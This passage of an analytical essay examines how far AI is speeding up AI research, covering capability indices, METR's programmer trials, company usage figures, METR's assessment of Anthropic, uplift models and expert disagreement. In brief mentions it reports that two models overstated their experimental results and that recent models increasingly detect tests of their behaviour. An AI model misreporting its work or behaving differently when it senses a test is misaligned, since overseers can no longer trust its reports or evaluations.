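The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its maths index, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The size of each step also depends on the assumed curve. For a question with a slope of 1, a rise in the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%, and the scores alone are not enough to confirm that the gains are equal. This affects claims about pace. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a finding that Anthropic's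 models have gained index points about twice as fast since October 2025.

The choice of tests also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. Epoch AI compared four measures in April 2026 and found that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. The trend for those models was two to three times as steep. All three measures relied heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do well. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

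An index can therefore climb quickly as AI gets better at what it already does well, even while the tasks it can't do still hold research back. Underestimating AI's progress would be more dangerous than overestimating it. If AI learned to do the last few research tasks, its index might rise by only a few points in the same month that research speed jumped.

### Real work looks different

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This score doesn't mean they would save 65% of the staff's time, because somebody would still have to find and fix what was missing.

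The gap looks much wider in figures from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated a time horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% success, from capability index scores for the best models of September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its employees' real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

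These numbers are a good reason to doubt any forecast that simply extends the METR chart, but I don't think they show that AI can only do ten-minute jobs. Employees give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, which a careful test designer would have removed. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon falls sharply. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation, well beyond the 16-hour limit up to which METR trusted its own tests.

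### Testing research directly

The more informative approach is to give AI a piece of research to do and judge the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch did this. Epoch chose a recent training technique, invented by humans, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked models that had never seen the paper on that technique to find something equally good, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up.

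Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the human method was already in their training data. A test like this stops being useful once that happens, so Epoch will need a new invention each time it runs one. Any single invention may also be unusually hard or easy to match.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original researchers rejected both papers. A second model running in different software failed in similar ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the result harder to explain away. However, the study covered only two questions, and researchers may judge other people's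 answers to their own questions harshly.

These results seem to conflict with an Anthropic experiment that Clark describes. A researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction to explore, and the agents then worked independently on an AI safety problem, how to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Their techniques scored better than the baseline Anthropic had designed, but only at a small scale, and the result did not carry over to a production model.

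The most likely explanation is that these agents had a score to improve. An agent that can measure each attempt can try many and keep what works, so it relies less on knowing in advance which ideas are good. That would also fit a report by the technology news site The Decoder that GPT-5.6 Sol, which managed only 15% in Epoch's test, carried out the later stages of training a smaller OpenAI model on its own. In research runs at the AI company Prime Intellect, agents also had a score to improve, but none came up with a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled ones in existing papers.

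How worrying this is depends on whether Clark is right about AI research. If the field advances mainly by trying variations and measuring them, agents could automate most of the work without much judgement. But people remain the bottleneck for now if progress depends on choosing what to measure.

METR tried to track that bottleneck in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations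 useful. But the article also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The two statements about evaluation design are hard to reconcile, but the ratings are the better guide to future progress. A count of useful evaluations could stay at zero for years while models approached the required standard, then rise quickly once they passed it. Ratings would show the models improving before then, as long as the same people kept rating the same kind of task. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

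Models that detect signs of a test may behave differently in it than they would outside one, which makes this evidence harder to interpret. In one of METR's *Notes* from November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often from signs that the setting is fake or that a task is a trap.

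## Can developers measure how much AI speeds up their own research?

Besides using tests, a developer can gauge how far AI has taken over its research by measuring uplift, meaning how much more its staff get done with AI than without it, and by looking for acceleration in its own results. Both are hard even for a company that owns all the data, because no company has a second research team working without AI for comparison. Someone has to estimate what the staff would have done without AI, and people are bad at that.

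### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers had described the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by saving the easy ones for it.

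| | Effect of AI on the time a job took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small. These programmers knew their projects unusually well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help in other settings and that later models might help in this one.

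The AI in the trial is long out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimated and actual speed still matters. After doing the work, they thought they had finished in 20% less time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast as normal. They had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). METR (2026) published these figures in February but called them very weak evidence of how much had changed, and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

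The study ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

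Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. With AI, all ten take 13.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 34%. If she keeps the last three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. As AI becomes more useful, people will keep more jobs out, so a trial like this will get worse at detecting uplift.

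METR has considered higher pay, shorter trials and fixed tasks. A frontier developer could go further and make some of its researchers work without AI in randomly chosen weeks. But if AI had doubled their output, the company would lose half of it in each of those weeks.

### What the companies count

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how their staff use AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a good measure of who writes the code, but not of how much faster the research goes. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

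In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. A task counted as a success only if Claude finished it without corrections. This success rate is a better measure of useful work than a count of lines of code, but another copy of Claude judged the results, and people still chose the problems. The mix of tasks can also change from month to month. If staff hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

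Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course during a project, gave models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge model given the project's outcome rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. The test therefore can't establish whether Claude has better judgement than the researchers, but it does suggest that Claude's judgement is improving.

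OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, mostly measures activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use but not what it achieves, since an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish a great deal or nothing.

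Among researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research progress, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so AI may explain only part of the increase. Agents still needed a lot of help. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

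A drop in requests for technical help is a more modest sign, but it may be more informative because nobody was trying to make that number look good. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for help, and one team stopped holding help sessions altogether. This still covers only one bottleneck, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures, because the work that AI can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

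In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added a capability index of its own. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This is compatible with the 12-minute horizon that Naam reported for OpenAI's research tasks, because his figure required 80% success. An agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of much shorter ones. The 46% also covers only the tasks that researchers thought worth delegating.

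### Asking the staff

None of these counts measures uplift directly, so companies also ask their employees to estimate it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research had found that people overestimate uplift. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true uplift would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people using much better tools.

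METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected that the survey had a small sample, problematic framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and in its wider argument it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey.

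METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do research in key areas. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence.

Surveys can therefore mislead in either direction. Anthropic reported that heavy users of an earlier model estimated a median uplift of 2, with a mean above 3. In *wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong, wunan didn't believe the estimate, citing METR's programmer trial. The trial is a good reason to distrust high estimates, but it doesn't establish the true uplift, and anyone who dismissed every high estimate because of it would also dismiss an accurate one.

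### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to get an uplift estimate out of Anthropic's code figures without asking anyone how they felt. Kwa (2026) starts with a standard economic model, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which research needs both code and other work such as thinking and discussing results. If AI helps only with code:

uplift = M^β

Here M is how many times more code researchers produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes β is one half, so an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

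Kwa shows that the uplift barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to the other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, which would free up a lot of time, and the uplift is about 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding. To produce that much code, they then need AI to have made coding only about four times faster, and the uplift is about 3.1.

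The code itself is a bigger source of error. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the programmer trial, suggested AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and perhaps half of it has very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and an uplift of only 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Kwa also has to assume that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, though he admits some may write extra code because AI has made it fun.

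Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. That could be true even if Kwa was right, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If AI lets each researcher do 2.83 times as much work but computing power stays constant, research speeds up by only 1.77 times. For the pace to double, each researcher must do about 3.5 times as much work. A company that watches only for a doubling of the overall pace would therefore raise no alarm even if each researcher's output had nearly tripled.

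### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

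METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR called its access to data unprecedented, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public evidence is weaker than what METR saw.

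The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

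| What METR estimated | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would mean that Anthropic did nearly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, while 1.1 times would mean almost no change. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the analyst draws the trend lines.

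METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. In that case their scores would be a poor guide to the pace at Anthropic, and 1.4 could be too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed that this was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but credited AI with most of what followed, for reasons it had to redact.

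METR found that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Most of the speed-up must therefore have come from people working with AI, which puts Anthropic well short of full automation.

The main rival explanation is that a single model made the trend look steeper. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class than Anthropic's earlier models and scored much higher than they did. If it caused a one-off jump, the old pace might return. Mowshowitz thinks this was a reasonable reading of the public models alone, but says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. dprkay finds that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Whether there was a jump or a steeper trend matters more for a forecast than the difference between 1.9 and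 2, because a jump happens once while a steeper trend keeps adding to the total.

METR also considered that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The tests behind the index are becoming too easy for the best models, and they cover well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. On the other hand, AI may be closer to automating key steps than the scores suggest. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

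Anthropic had independently reached a similar number. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

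This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but METR and Anthropic used much of the same data, so any flaw in that data would affect both results. A company with full access can apparently tell that its research has sped up, but not yet whether the speed-up is modest or very large.

### From double the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that doubling the pace takes an enormous gain in researchers' productivity, though a doubling may sound modest for a company whose engineers write eight times as much code. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted report.

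Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and the total then doubled from two units to four. Computing power did not speed up, so it still contributes one unit and better methods must contribute three, which means progress in methods is three times as fast. If computing power used to contribute only half as much as methods, the same doubling means progress in methods is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

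**Researchers also need experiments.** Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

progress in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI adds labour but no computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Good ideas get harder to find, and faster progress makes this happen sooner. Before AI helped much, the company kept up by hiring. If its human staff keeps growing at the old rate, AI's uplift has to keep rising for the company to hold the faster pace for several months. Cotra therefore estimates today's uplift at around 10, but says it could easily be much higher or lower.

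An uplift of 10 speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because the extra researchers would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. The match with her own estimate is interesting, but self-reports have been wrong before, and other reasonable assumptions would have given her a different answer.

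The assumption about experiments makes a particularly large difference. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, the second step gives a range of 3.5 to 7.4. If labour matters much less than computing power, with an exponent of 0.3, the range is 10 to 39.

The starting figure matters just as much. If the true acceleration were 1.4 (the estimate that includes all developers) and AI caused all of it, methods would have progressed 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the second step would give a labour uplift of 2.6 to 3.2, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. But Kwa's figure comes from code written in the spring, and Anthropic's models improved a lot between then and October. Either low acceleration or rapid growth in uplift over the summer would explain why his estimate is so far below Cotra's. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much useful code its researchers write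 each month and how they divide their time.

### Who was surprised

Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. She wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year. The finding reached the general public the same day, when Scripps News carried an Associated Press story about it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

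Several specialists had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of his range equals the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it, so the assessment counts against his forecast but does not refute it.

Mowshowitz was surprised that they were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had published its own account in early September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that month about AI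 building the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz thought that people with inside information had been loud about it and that outsiders should have believed them.

Outsiders had some reason not to recognise that AI was speeding up developers' research. Anthropic itself had said in April that the speedup was "well short of" a doubling, METR's trial had shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed, and most of OpenAI's figures counted activity. But by September, two rival companies had said publicly that AI was speeding up their research, and one had given a figure. Although Greenblatt and METR's team were already looking for this change, METR still needed eleven weeks of privileged access to estimate its size. It published the result in November 2026, about thirteen months after the date from which it measured the faster pace.

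## Why do experts read the same landmark results differently?

Cotra found METR's report on Anthropic very important. Twelve days after METR published it, Salvaggio (2026) still described recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, as speculative, and asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what exactly the "self" was. Cotra and Salvaggio had both seen METR's main figures, but they disagreed about what such figures imply.

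### How evidence can leave people as far apart as before

A new result should change someone's mind only as far as it fits one view better than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the view is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at 60%, while Ben and Carl put it at 5%. AI then proves a famous conjecture. Anna and Ben both think such a proof is three times as likely if an explosion is coming. Carl expects AI to become very good at mathematics either way.

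| Chance of an explosion | Before | After one proof | After four proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 82% | 99% |
| Ben | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| Carl | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Anna and Ben give the first proof the same weight as evidence, yet it widens the gap between their estimates from 55 percentage points to 68. After four proofs the gap narrows to 18 points, provided each proof adds new evidence. Carl's estimate never changes, which is reasonable if he expected the proofs all along.

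People like Ben and Carl therefore disagree about the fraction in the formula because their estimates depend on how they think research works. Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop often talked past each other because they had different models in mind. In one, AI multiplies researchers' productivity, first by perhaps 20% and eventually by 1,000 times, with each gain helping to produce the next. In another, productivity also rises, but each gain is too small to produce the next, so progress fizzles out. In a third, the tasks AI can't do limit the pace of research. In the last, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work from them, so they stay central even if research goes very fast.

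AI models used to struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Somebody expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while somebody expecting fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once engineers fixed it.

### Explosion, bottlenecks or a normal technology

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and make today's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. On this view, any sign that AI can do research matters a great deal.

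*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, also predicts momentous changes within a few years, with AI central to its own development. But a runaway loop has to keep amplifying itself without losing efficiency, and the essay predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. People who hold this view pay most attention to whatever AI still does badly.

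The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first swapped their steam engines for electric ones. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity allowed a completely different factory layout, and to change hiring, training and labour law to match. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't regard themselves as AI sceptics, expect AI to transform the world over decades in the same way, even if its abilities keep improving fast.

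Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about AI's effects, so they think impressive results should hardly count against it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone doubt their views, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not persuade anyone to adopt them. They also wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

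Narayanan has since changed his view on that last point. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said companies could achieve RSI in the lab and that people should take it seriously. He still thought superintelligence would not follow automatically, because a new medicine, for instance, would need trials that can take 10 to 15 years. In September, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's chart of how much work it hands to AI. He said developers might soon overcome the known weaknesses of AI systems as researchers, but he still expected no sudden change, because people would keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He pointed out that software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code ship moderately faster and still need engineers.

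A discontinuity would change Narayanan's mind, and he says one could come through recursive self-improvement (RSI). He and Kapoor also planned to turn their tests of AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform whole fields. They wrote that if agents reached those thresholds, it would put much more strain on their claim that other barriers slow AI's effects. This evidence would come late for someone trying to recognise the crunch period, because AI research could speed up tenfold inside one company while hospitals and law firms adopted AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

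### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with outstanding forecasting records had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025, while specialists had given it 8.6%.

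Those forecasts clearly failed, but the result was much weaker evidence about what would happen next. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued for years about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually. In 2022 they chose the Olympiad as something to bet on. Christiano, who expected gradual change, put the chance of gold by 2025 at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. By the formula above, the medal favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. Someone who had given his view a 30% chance of being right would raise that to about 46%.

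Sceptics reasonably replied that contest problems take hours, have known answers and come with a marking scheme, while research problems usually have none of these features.

### The proofs of 2026

That reply became much weaker within about a year. Fortune (2026) reported that in May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. It also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In November, AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem in five pages.

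These were real research problems that experts had failed to solve, but people dispute what the proofs imply about research in general. When Quanta Magazine set out how it would cover such results, one of its questions was whether AI had solved a hard problem or shown that the problem was simpler than it seemed. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. That is weak evidence that the problem was easy, since people often simplify a proof once they know one exists. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI invented a completely new construction for its proof.

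Specialists were struck most by results close to their own work. OpenAI's AI solved a problem in quantum computing theory that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that this batch of results affected him in a way earlier ones had not. He had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, until AI disproved it. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was most excited by another of the summer's results, about the difficulty of computing a quantity called the permanent, which he had studied for years. Outside their own fields, even experts have to rely on others to judge how hard a problem was.

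Proofs are hard to interpret partly because mathematicians have long used some skills as proxies for others, as the mathematician Matt Baker points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). Only a well-trained mathematician could prove an important theorem, and that person could usually also develop theories and teach students. A great proof by a human is therefore strong evidence of general research ability. The same proof by an AI is weaker evidence, because an AI that can prove theorems may not have the other skills.

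People had posed all these questions, and the answers could be checked. Narayanan argued in his keynote that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, and that language models seemed far from making the great discoveries that connect distant fields. If Moshkovitz is right, the second claim looks weaker than it did in July, but the first still holds.

AI research is a mixture of the two. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that it has many clear measures of success, such as how efficiently a model trains. But nobody can check in advance which project deserves a month of computing power. The proofs should sway anyone who thought AI couldn't have deep new ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that it can choose what to work on. Epoch AI's failed attempt that same autumn to get AI to match a new training method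 is a reason to doubt that it can.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

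Each camp can cite this review without distorting it. Someone who expects an explosion can point out that one model reached in April the level that the trend implied for November. Someone who expects bottlenecks can point out that the gain in finding flaws is unclear. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can point to how people responded, with Anthropic giving defenders a head start and then releasing a model of the same class with safeguards in June.

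One model seven months ahead of the trend isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper. That depends on whether later models stay seven months ahead, fall back or pull further ahead. Hacking is also a narrow skill. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, say AI could become superhuman in areas like hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

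### What studies of expert opinion have found

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

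Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said people at the companies had watched earlier arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said anybody who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants noted that researchers who share the companies' outlook tend to leave universities to join them, which would produce a split even if working there didn't change anyone's mind.

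The study is small, and only 14% of the people invited took part, but participants also described what would change their views. Coding ability came up in eight interviews, with one professor suggesting 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Demonstrations such as contest wins, new algorithms or an AI training a model by itself came up in five. Much of this has since happened, so interviewing the same people again would be a good test of whether evidence changes their minds.

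*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of AGI forecasts for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and directed, checked and revised by the researchers. It attributes some of the disagreement to definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of jobs it was 2116. Yet people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

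Sarma and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to three questions:

- **Are current methods enough to reach AGI?** The best evidence would be whether much larger models cope with genuinely new kinds of problem.
- **How fast would AGI spread through the economy?** This may be impossible to settle gradually, because both sides can explain rapid sign-ups combined with weak productivity figures.
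- **How fast would AI improve after reaching human level?** The share of AI research that AI does would be the most direct evidence, although more automation might merely keep progress at its present pace.

### A partial agreement

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper shows how far the idea of an intelligence explosion has spread. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently find out how much companies have automated their research.

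The paper also takes the bottlenecks seriously. It cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research effort, where anything above 1 means that progress would accelerate after full automation. If returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about 18 months. But the paper describes the evidence on computing power as mixed, and acknowledges that it lacks direct evidence on how much slow steps such as three-month training runs would hold progress back.

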